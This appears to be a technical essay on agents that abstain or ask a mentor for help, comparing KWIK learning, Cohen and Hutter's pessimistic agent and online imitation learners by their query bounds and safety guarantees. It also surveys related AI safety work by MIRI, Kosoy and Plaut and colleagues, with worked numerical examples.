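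The post also argues for KWIK over methods in which the learner invents its own questions, because such questions may be too strange to yield useful answers. The KWIK learner, the pessimistic agent and the imitator ask only about situations that have come up, which people are more likely to understand.

When the pessimistic agent asks, it learns what the mentor would do and, from the observation and reward that follow, what that action leads to. It doesn't learn what would have happened after a different action. When the robot's mentor does the usual job, the robot sees another reward of 0.8 but learns nothing about the drop beside the platform. The robot can't tell whether the mentor is avoiding the edge because a fall would be fatal or has never considered going there. In a yes-or-no problem, by contrast, a single correct label gives the learner everything it wanted to know about that input.

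The rewards still allow the agent to do better than its mentor, as it did with the coin-flip mentor, when it learned from the rewards that heads was worth more than tails. The designers would consider this an improvement only if the rewards measure what the designers want. The imitator doesn't depend on rewards, so it avoids the risk that they measure the wrong thing.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor's policy is in the agent's class, but nothing about the mentor's competence. Their guarantee of mentor-level performance therefore still holds with a poor mentor, but is less useful. Plaut and colleagues instead require the class of mentor policies to be learnable in the ordinary online sense, which is a weaker requirement than KWIK-learnability. For example, the policies "decline card i and approve the rest" are learnable in this sense even with infinitely many cards, when no KWIK bound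 exists.

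## What a bound on queries promises

Suppose the bank expects to handle a million payments and wants to know how many its analyst will have to check. With a KWIK learner, the bank can work out a maximum before the first payment arrives, and the same maximum holds for a billion payments. The guarantees for the other two agents don't limit the number of queries. The pessimistic agent's query probability tends to zero, and the expected sum of the imitator's cubed query probabilities is finite.

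### Counting the questions

The coin learner's KWIK bound does not depend on the length of the run. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the analyst checks 185 payments to a new merchant. At five minutes each, that is about 15 hours of work, which the bank can plan for.

A probability can tend to zero very slowly. Suppose an agent asks with probability 1/ln t at step t, starting from step 3. These probabilities sum to about 79,000 expected questions over the first million steps. At step one million, the agent still asks about once every 14 steps. Its query probability falls to 1% only at step e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43.

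Cohen and Hutter's theorem on queries allows this, and would even allow an agent to ask at every one of the first million steps, provided that its probability of asking tended to zero afterwards. The number of questions can also be tiny. The robot with β = 0.9 had a 0.85% chance of asking at each step until its first question showed it what the mentor would do, so on average it asked its only question at about step 118.

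The imitator's guarantee rules out asking with probability 1/ln t at step t, because the sum of the cubes of those probabilities reaches about 500 after a million steps and grows without limit. It allows a probability of 1/√t, for which the cubes add up to only about 2.6 over an infinite run, even though the expected number of questions reaches 1,999 after a million steps and never stops growing.

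| Query probability at step t | Expected questions in a million steps | Expected questions in a billion steps | Sum of cubes over an infinite run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first 185 steps, then 0 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 1/√t | 1,999 | about 63,000 | about 2.6 |
| 1/ln t, from step 3 | about 79,000 | about 51 million | Infinite |

The coin learner asks far fewer questions than the 1/√t agent but has a much larger sum of cubes, because cubing makes small probabilities far smaller. A million steps with a query probability of 0.1% produce about 1,000 questions but add only 0.001 to the sum of cubes.

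An agent that followed either of the last two schedules would ask infinitely many questions with probability 1. This is a consequence of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, which applies to independent events whose probabilities sum to infinity.

### From a sum of cubes to a number of questions

The finite sum of cubes does limit how fast the imitator's questions can accumulate. Let θ_t be the query probability at step t, and let s again be the limit on the expected sum of cubes. One case of Hölder's inequality, which holds for any non-negative numbers a_t and b_t, is

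Σ a_t b_t ≤ (Σ a_t³)^(1/3) × (Σ b_t^(3/2))^(2/3)

If we set a_t = θ_t and b_t = 1 and add up the first T steps, the last factor is T^(2/3). This gives

θ₁ + … + θ_T ≤ (θ₁³ + … + θ_T³)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The query probabilities depend on what happens during the run, so we take the average of both sides over all possible runs. The average of a cube root is never more than the cube root of the average. Therefore

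expected questions by step T ≤ s^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

For the 1/√t agent, s is about 2.6, so the formula allows about 13,800 questions in a million steps, roughly seven times the number the agent actually asks. An agent could reach this limit exactly by asking with a constant probability of about 1.4% for a million steps and never asking again.

Dividing the bound by T shows that the agent asks a question on at most (s/T)^(1/3) of its steps, on average. The run has to be a thousand times as long to cut this limit to a tenth of its value.

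The values of s in the imitator's theorem are much larger than 2.6. For the two models of the analyst, with α = 0.1, s is 120,000. The formula allows about 493,000 questions in a million payments, or nearly half of them. If the run has fewer than 120,000 payments, the formula gives a number larger than the number of payments, so it doesn't limit the questions at all. It guarantees that questions average at most 1% of payments only after 120 billion payments. A typical run in this example has about 24 questions in total.

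The proof of the theorem on unlikely events in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* uses the same inequality. An informal outline of that proof describes the expected number of queries as growing like t², but this must be a slip, since an agent cannot make more than t queries in t steps. The t² in the theorem itself comes from cubing t^(2/3).

The proof also has to apply the inequality to only the runs where a particular rare event happens. If the event happens in one run in a million, the sum of cubes in those runs could average a million times s, raising the limit on queries 100-fold. The 1/√t agent's limit would rise from 13,800 to 1.38 million, more than the number of steps. By contrast, a KWIK bound and the accuracy guarantee have to hold together in at least a fraction 1 − δ of all runs.

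The sum of cubes is more informative about steps with a high query probability. Each step on which the imitator asks with probability at least 1/2 adds at least 1/8 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 8s. Cohen and Hutter's theorem implies only that the pessimistic agent has finitely many such steps.

If every model of the demonstrator is deterministic, the imitator's query probability is always 0 or 1. Cubing does not change either number, so s directly limits the expected number of questions, even for an infinite class of models. The limit is still very loose: for the 90 models of the bar's manager, with α = 1/90, it is about 3.2 billion, while the proof for enumeration gives a limit of 89.

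### Why the teacher has to stay on call

The bank can't use any of these three kinds of general bound to predict when the last question will come. The coin learner is an exception because it asks all its questions at the start. For other learners, the timing depends on when the environment produces an unfamiliar input. The bank's environment includes thieves, who may choose to act on a Sunday night.

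Suppose a KWIK learner has not queried its analyst for a year, so the bank lets the analyst go. Then an unfamiliar kind of payment arrives, and the learner abstains. With nobody to give it the correct label, it learns nothing and abstains again the next time. The KWIK bound no longer applies, because its proof assumes that the learner receives an answer after every abstention. The bank must still approve or decline each payment. Thieves will send more of these payments if it approves them all, but declining them all would turn away honest customers.

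The bank can safely dismiss the analyst once the learner has asked as many questions as the bound allows, or once the version space contains a single hypothesis. The learner may never reach either point. For example, the bar's owner could ask 80 questions in the first month and then see only familiar groups of patrons for years, with several hypotheses still left. A KWIK bound limits how many questions the analyst answers, but not how long the analyst has to be available. When questions are rare, keeping someone available may cost much more than the answers.

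The imitator has the same problem without the fixed limit. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* calls it an "obvious downside" that training never ends. If an imitator followed the 1/√t schedule, it would be asking about once every thousand steps by the millionth step. A demonstrator who then left for a thousand steps would have about a 63% chance of missing at least one question. The imitator would ask about 830 more questions during the second million steps.

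An absent mentor is also a safety problem for the pessimistic agent. The agent must defer when every policy has a worst-case value of 0, and the proof that it avoids unprecedented events relies on this rule. Without a mentor, it would have to choose among actions that each lead to zero reward in some model it takes seriously. If doing nothing is one of those actions, its worst-case value is also 0, so the agent would have no assurance of safety even if its designers made doing nothing the default.

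### A low count does not imply safety

A program that labels every payment legitimate asks no questions, and the agents described here can do the same if their designers choose the wrong settings. With α = 1, the imitator's top set contains only the most probable model, so there is never any disagreement within the set and the imitator never asks. Since it learns only from answers, it copies the model with the highest prior weight forever.

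If β is 0.8, the robot on the platform also steps off without asking. On the ground, every action gives the same tiny reward, so the robot learns that the mentor could do no better and has no reason to ask there either. An engineer who looked only at the number of questions couldn't tell this robot from one that had learned its job perfectly.

A KWIK learner with the wrong hypothesis class can stay within its query bound while making one inaccurate prediction after another. An imitator that always asked would match its demonstrator exactly but be useless. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* therefore presents three results together, because any two would be uninteresting without the third: queries become rare, the true model probably stays in the top set, and the imitator's action probabilities approach the demonstrator's.

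The three frameworks also protect different things:

| | KWIK learner | Pessimistic agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on questions | A fixed number for the whole run | The query probability tends to 0 | The expected sum of cubed query probabilities is at most s |
| Most questions in a million steps | The KWIK bound | No limit below a million | An average of 10,000 × s^(1/3), if that is below a million |
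| Can it ask forever? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it protects | The accuracy of every prediction | Long-run value compared with the mentor's, and the absence of unprecedented events caused by the agent | The probabilities of actions and events, compared with the demonstrator's |
| Chance that the protection fails | At most δ | 0 for long-run value, and at most (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)) for an event E | At most α/w that the true model ever leaves the top set |

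A KWIK learner's accurate predictions do not guarantee good decisions. The pessimistic agent's guarantee about value covers the results of its decisions, but only in the long run and only relative to what the mentor would achieve from the same situation. Its guarantee about events applies from the first step.

The imitator's guarantee covers whole histories as well as single actions. One of its theorems limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histories that the imitator produces and those that the demonstrator would have produced. This measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the imitator was in charge. If the true model stays in the top set, the divergence over the first T steps is at most

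s^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The numerator of the first term is the bound on the number of queries derived from Hölder's inequality. The divergence may grow forever, but its average per step tends to zero.

A firm limit on questions would also make the imitator safer. As long as the true model is in the top set, each step can multiply the probability of an event, relative to the demonstrator, by at most 1 + θ_t. Since 1 + θ is never more than e^θ, if the query probabilities θ_t summed to at most Q in every run, no event could become more than e^Q times as likely. With Q = 2, that factor is about 7.4, even over an infinite run. With the 1/√t schedule, the product of the 1 + θ_t factors exceeds 10^860 after a million steps, so the bound gives no useful protection against ordinary accidents.

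### Why the pessimistic agent has no finite bound

Part of the reason is Cohen and Hutter's proof by contradiction, which shows that the mentor's advantage must disappear but not when. The proof relies on long sequences of deferrals that are extremely rare.

Suppose γ is 0.9, Z is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the true world-model and the true mentor-model each keep at least a tenth of the weight. To rule out a lasting advantage of 0.7, the proof needs sequences of 12 consecutive deferrals. It guarantees a probability of at least 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 for each deferral, and so at least about 2 × 10^−40 for all 12. Events this rare still keep happening in an infinite run, but the probability is too low to give a useful limit on the time the agent needs.

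Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they point to a more basic obstacle: traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments. An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. In one of Kosoy's two environments, an agent without a mentor can expect a regret of at least 500,000 over a million steps, and this regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

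In 2020, the only finite performance bounds Cohen and Hutter knew of for agents in general environments were for on-policy prediction, or predicting what follows from the actions the agent actually takes. The imitator's theorems later gave finite error bounds for an agent that acts in such environments. But the imitator has an easier task, because it only has to copy the demonstrator, not find out which actions lead to the most reward.

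### Could a fixed count hold in environments with traps?

Traps rule out a general limit on lost reward, but not necessarily a limit on questions. When the agent only makes predictions, a KWIK-style limit on the number of abstentions is possible even if the models depend on the entire history. Lattimore and colleagues give explicit constants for their Bayesian learner. With three equally weighted models and predicted probabilities that must be within 0.1 of the truth, the learner abstains at most about 12,300 times with 95% probability (δ = 0.05), however long it runs. They expect fewer abstentions in easier cases, because the worst case requires only one model at a time to disagree with the average.

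This learner only predicts, so it can neither lead an agent into a trap nor keep one out. If it watched the robot fall from the platform, it could then predict with perfect accuracy that the robot would never earn another reward.

A fixed limit on the number of questions can also hold for an agent that acts. The imitator asks the bar's manager at most 89 questions in any environment, with or without traps, but it can never do better than the manager.

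The count breaks down when there are infinitely many possible traps. Suppose a robot finds a new lever at every step. Pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 and leaving it alone gives 0.5, but at most one lever is a trap that ends nearly all reward. The mentor knows which lever, if any, is the trap and pulls all the others.

With 90 levers, 90 questions are enough, because the robot can ask about each lever. With an endless supply of levers and a limit of 100 questions, it has to decide about almost all of them without asking. It can leave those levers alone and earn half as much as the mentor, or pull them and, in at least one possible environment, almost certainly fall into the trap. No fixed number of questions lets it both match the mentor and be nearly certain of avoiding the trap in every one of these environments. The bank had the same problem with an unlimited number of cards, one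 of which might be stolen.

The pessimistic agent also has this problem, because its protection against unprecedented events depends on prior weights. Its theorem gives a positive guarantee for a lever only if the world-model in which all reward ends after that lever is pulled has a prior weight above 1 − β. With β = 0.9999, this threshold is 0.0001. Prior weights add up to 1, so fewer than 10,000 models can exceed it, and the theorem gives no positive guarantee for the infinitely many remaining levers.

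Lattimore and colleagues' bound behaves similarly when the class is infinite. Suppose the first model has a prior weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, with the same accuracy and δ as before. If the first model is true, their bound allows about 8,200 abstentions. If the tenth is true, it allows about 6.8 million. The bound is finite for every model and does not depend on the length of the run, but it has no maximum across the class.

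## Research that joins abstaining with asking for help

The pessimistic agent and the imitator seem to come from a different line of research than KWIK, even though KWIK is twelve years older than the pessimistic agent and, in simple cases, the imitator's rule for asking is the same as a KWIK algorithm. Cohen and Hutter credit Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent as the direct inspiration for the pessimistic agent. Their related-work section compares it with "ask for help" algorithms, the oldest by Clouse (1997), and doesn't mention KWIK. The related-work section of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* covers theory and experiments on imitation, and doesn't mention KWIK either. The imitator's caution comes from the pessimistic agent.

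Hutter knew about KWIK, since he proved a KWIK bound for a Bayesian learner with Lattimore and Sunehag in 2013. KWIK may have influenced the later agents without being cited, but the two related-work sections contain no evidence of this. It is a precedent in the sense that it offered an earlier answer to a similar problem.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, does not refer to KWIK. Their 2025 follow-up cites the original KWIK paper as one of three representative theoretical works on agents that act cautiously when uncertain. By then, AI safety researchers had been interested in KWIK for almost a decade.

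### Inductive ambiguity identification

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) proposed eight research topics for making very capable AI systems safe. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The first topic, inductive ambiguity identification, is getting a system to notice when its training data do not settle how to classify a new case, and to ask a human only then.

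They illustrate the problem with a well-known parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so it had only learned to recognise brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank, and the human's label would then rule out the brightness hypothesis.

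Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and they cite KWIK as a precedent. KWIK's guarantee differs in that it requires accuracy from the first prediction but sets no time after which the learner stops needing answers.

KWIK appealed to these researchers because it doesn't assume a fixed distribution of inputs. Most other methods that let a learner choose what to ask either made that assumption or worked only for very simple hypothesis classes. If the Soviets found out about the tank classifier and started disguising their tanks as American ones, the pictures would depend on how the system behaves, and a guarantee based on the old distribution would no longer apply.

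Taylor and colleagues also faulted KWIK because efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions with few dimensions, and because its guarantee required the class to contain a correct hypothesis. Szita and Szepesvári's agnostic version relaxes that requirement, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear functions. If the number doubled with each dimension, a problem with 20 dimensions could require about a million labels. An ordinary KWIK learner needs at most 20 labels for that problem when the function is exactly linear and there is no noise.

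### A prior that is only partly right

MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) is based on a talk in which Jessica Taylor discussed these problems. Taylor objected to assuming realizability because the universe is too large for a learner to represent in full as one of its hypotheses. She was therefore trying a Bayesian approach that replaces realizability with an assumption about priors.

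Suppose the learner has a prior Q over all the functions f that could assign labels to inputs. There is also a better prior P, which the learner doesn't know. The "grain of truth" assumption is that, for some number k and every function f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

The learner should then do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start.

The assumption is useful because it limits how far the learner can underestimate a risk. Suppose k is 100 and a system calculates, using Q, that its plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. P gives no function more than 100 times the weight that Q gives it, so under P the chance is at most one in 10,000. If P is certain of a single function, the assumption only requires this function to have a prior weight of at least 1/k, which is the usual Bayesian form of realizability. But P can also spread its weight over millions of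 functions, each very improbable under Q.

This work was unfinished in 2017. Taylor reported initial results suggesting that a learner could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as predicting labels one at a time.

In their second research topic, Taylor and colleagues asked whether a system that should consult a human whenever it is unsure could instead take "do what a trusted human would have done" as its whole objective. They wanted a statistical guarantee that a system trained on a person's answers would eventually give good answers reliably. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* later proved guarantees of this kind, but only for an idealised learner whose candidate policies include the person's true policy.

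### Kosoy's delegative learning

Kosoy was also a MIRI research associate, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019). But delegative reinforcement learning belongs to the tradition of asking for help. Kosoy takes the setting from Clouse's work and adds a regret bound for an agent that gets only one attempt in an environment that may contain traps. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that relies on human help or prior knowledge to avoid traps.

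The bound requires the true environment to be one of finitely many Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states. According to a summary by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor must also take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The agent's average regret then goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, that is, as the agent looks further ahead.

These conditions allow the agent to do better than its mentor. Suppose a robot can do a job in ten ways, three of which would destroy it, and the mentor uses the best way only 1% of the time. Any way the mentor uses must be safe, so the robot can repeat it and compare the rewards. The robot would need to ask 100 questions, on average, to see the best way. After that, it could use that way every time.

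Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee about reward, a regret bound includes everything the agent loses by falling into a trap. However, this bound applies to a much smaller set of environments. Plaut and colleagues point out that Kosoy's method has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is feasible here only because there are finitely many hypotheses. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, and 20 yes-or-no features can describe more than a million states.

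An earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed a countable set of hypotheses, as universal AI does, in exchange for much stronger assumptions about the mentor. A mentor who is more likely to choose an action the better it is would qualify, but merely staying out of traps would not be enough. The agent in that version also had to learn from the mentor which outcomes were desirable.

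### Avoiding a catastrophe

The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues does without Bayesian inference. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t, and either takes an action y_t or lets the mentor choose. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs for all T steps gives the probability of avoiding a catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's probability and its own:

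R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

Multiplying the chances of staying safe at each step makes this a demanding standard. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to go to zero as the planned number of steps grows, while ordinary online learning requires only the average regret per step to do so.

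The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people find out whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to a new input, it relies on an assumption called local generalization. If the mentor would choose π(x) for input x, then for some constant L and any other input x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

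In other words, an action that is right for one input is nearly right for similar inputs. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, an agent that handles the 3.1 mm spot the way the mentor would handle the 3 mm spot adds at most 0.01 to the probability of a catastrophe.

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks questions on a vanishing share of all steps, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the highest possible value, even if it knows L and every future input.

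The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and draws the inputs at random. A coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is safe at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is L/(2f).

With more sections, the agent has to guess more often, but each wrong guess is less dangerous. If there were as many sections as steps and L were 1, even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps. The table shows the results, with L = 1, for an agent that asks T^(2/3) questions, each in a different section, and guesses everywhere else.

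| Steps | Questions | Sections | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | About 32% |
| 1 billion | 1 million | About 32 million | About 2% |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 10 billion | About 0.0004% |

A mentor who knows the right action for every section would never cause a catastrophe.

### When a few questions are enough

The proof works because the mentor's policy could be any pattern of coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by restricting the class of possible mentor policies, which the agent has to know. There are two versions of the condition:

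1. The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case an adversary may choose every input.
2. The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth, meaning that the adversary chooses only a distribution for each input, and no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

With σ = 0.1, for example, thieves could raise the probability of a payment falling in some range from its normal 1% to at most 10%. They couldn't send the same amount every time. Payment limits that can be any real number have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of 1, so they meet the second condition. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against an unrestricted adversary.

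The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the whole policy class. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that recommended a different action. At other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has already recommended that policy's action for a similar input, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

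For inputs described by n numbers, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

where d is the relevant dimension of the policy class. The expected number of questions is at most of the order of

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. The share of steps with a question does go to zero, but very slowly if n is large. Over a million steps, the first factor of the second formula is 100,000 for n = 1 and about 720,000 for n = 10.

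The 2025 paper uses slightly different settings, which show more clearly how the regret can shrink. With n = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/4) mistakes. Each happens close to an input for which the mentor recommended the same action, so it adds at most L/√T to the risk. Over a million steps, the agent makes about 32 mistakes, with a total risk of about 0.03L. Over a trillion steps, it makes about 1,000 mistakes, but the total risk falls to about 0.001L.

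A KWIK learner cannot make this trade because it treats every inaccurate prediction as equally unacceptable. Plaut and colleagues' agent would be in the same position if every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal. They prove that avoiding catastrophe would then be impossible in general, even with a finite VC dimension and σ-smooth inputs. Their agent avoids the difficulty of never being wrong because it can make mistakes where they do little harm.

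### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that avoids catastrophe could also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions, while asking fewer and fewer questions. In the 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can, even when the process has infinitely many states.

Regret here is the reward the mentor would have earned by acting from the start, minus what the agent earned. The two may end up in completely different states. The PAC-MDP definition counted only one bad step for the robot that stepped off its platform, but compared with a mentor who stayed on and earned 0.8 per step, the robot's regret after a million steps is 800,000.

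The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. Start with a learner that sees the mentor's choice at every step. Let it ask at random on about k of the T steps and learn only from those. Its limit on mistakes is T/k times the original limit for k steps.
2. Make the learner also ask whenever an input is unfamiliar. Its remaining mistakes then happen only near familiar inputs, where they do little harm, so it avoids catastrophes.
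3. Use the same algorithm in the decision process. If it keeps its regret about catastrophes below R in every problem of the second kind, its regret about reward is at most (T + 1)R.

The third step treats ending up in a worse state than the mentor as a kind of catastrophe. An agent that is very unlikely to do this must usually be in states about as good as the mentor's. The reward at each time step is at most 1, so even a lasting difference reduces the expected total reward by at most about T times the probability that it arises.

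In the final result, both the regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. Over a million steps, this is about 32,000 for n = 1 and 534,000 for n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. The bounds grow this fast because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

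The algorithm ignores rewards and learns only from the mentor's choices, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it cannot discover a policy better than the mentor's. It also needs an exact measure of how far each input is from the earlier ones. In practice, that would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Abstaining when nobody answers

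A company with thousands of robots may not have a mentor for each one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only choose between following an existing policy and doing nothing. Doing nothing always gives a reward of 0, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The agent knows that the policy works for a typical input and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

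Unlike a KWIK learner, which gets feedback only when it abstains, this agent sees a noisy reward only when it acts.

An agent needs to be cautious, but caution sometimes doesn't help. Liaw and Plaut show that if extremely unusual inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret. But suppose L = 1 and there are 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000. The policy might earn 1 each time, or it might lose 999. An agent that never acts could miss a total reward of 1,000, while an agent that acts even once could lose 999. The agent can't find out which case it is in without risking that loss, so no algorithm can do well in both.

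Better results are possible if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the typical input, and stops acting in parts of that region where evidence shows that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. The average regret per step goes to zero, although the bound on regret grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

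### Choosing when to ask a demonstrator

Selective asking in imitation learning began as a way to save the demonstrator's time. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* reviews theory for tasks that restart after T steps. An early method by Syed and Schapire learns from complete demonstrations and needs on the order of T³/ε labels to keep the error rate below ε. In 2014, Judah and colleagues let the learner decide when to ask, which reduced this to the order of T log(T³/ε). For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is 100 million and the second is about 1,800.

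The saving depends on extra assumptions. Judah and colleagues assume that the hypothesis class contains the truth and has a finite VC dimension, and that the learner has identical copies of the environment to practise in. They also limit the error rate over an episode, which would not protect a robot from one fatal mistake.

Experimenters have used several signals to decide when an agent should ask for help. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a separate function to predict the imitator's error, and the imitator asked for help when the predicted error exceeded a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) trained several imitators and had them defer to the demonstrator when they disagreed too much, which resembles a KWIK learner's rule. The environment also restarted in these experiments.

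Hoque and colleagues (2021) noticed that a person may prefer answering several questions in a row to being interrupted repeatedly. Their imitator starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. It asks more questions but interrupts the person less often. This approach is worse under a bound that only counts questions, even though it may burden the person less.

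### Language models that admit ignorance

Taylor and colleagues asked whether some variant of KWIK could work for neural networks, which they described in 2016 as notoriously overconfident. Training can make large language models, which are neural networks, say "I don't know" more often. A simple way is to give the model a point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. As with the bank's program, a larger penalty makes abstaining the better choice more often.

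Suppose a model trained in this way abstains on 20% of test questions and gets 95% of the others right, so it is wrong on 4% of all questions. Over a million similar questions, it would give about 40,000 wrong answers and abstain about 200,000 times. This abstention rate is closer to Rivest and Sloan's limit on the share of unanswered cases than to a KWIK bound, but Rivest and Sloan also require every definite answer to be correct.

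Like a PAC guarantee, the test result depends on the mix of questions, so users who look for the model's blind spots could get a wrong answer almost every time. KWIK's accuracy requirement has to hold even for those users.

The model's training also doesn't limit how often it will abstain. It can abstain on the same question forever unless someone gives it the answer and it learns from that answer.
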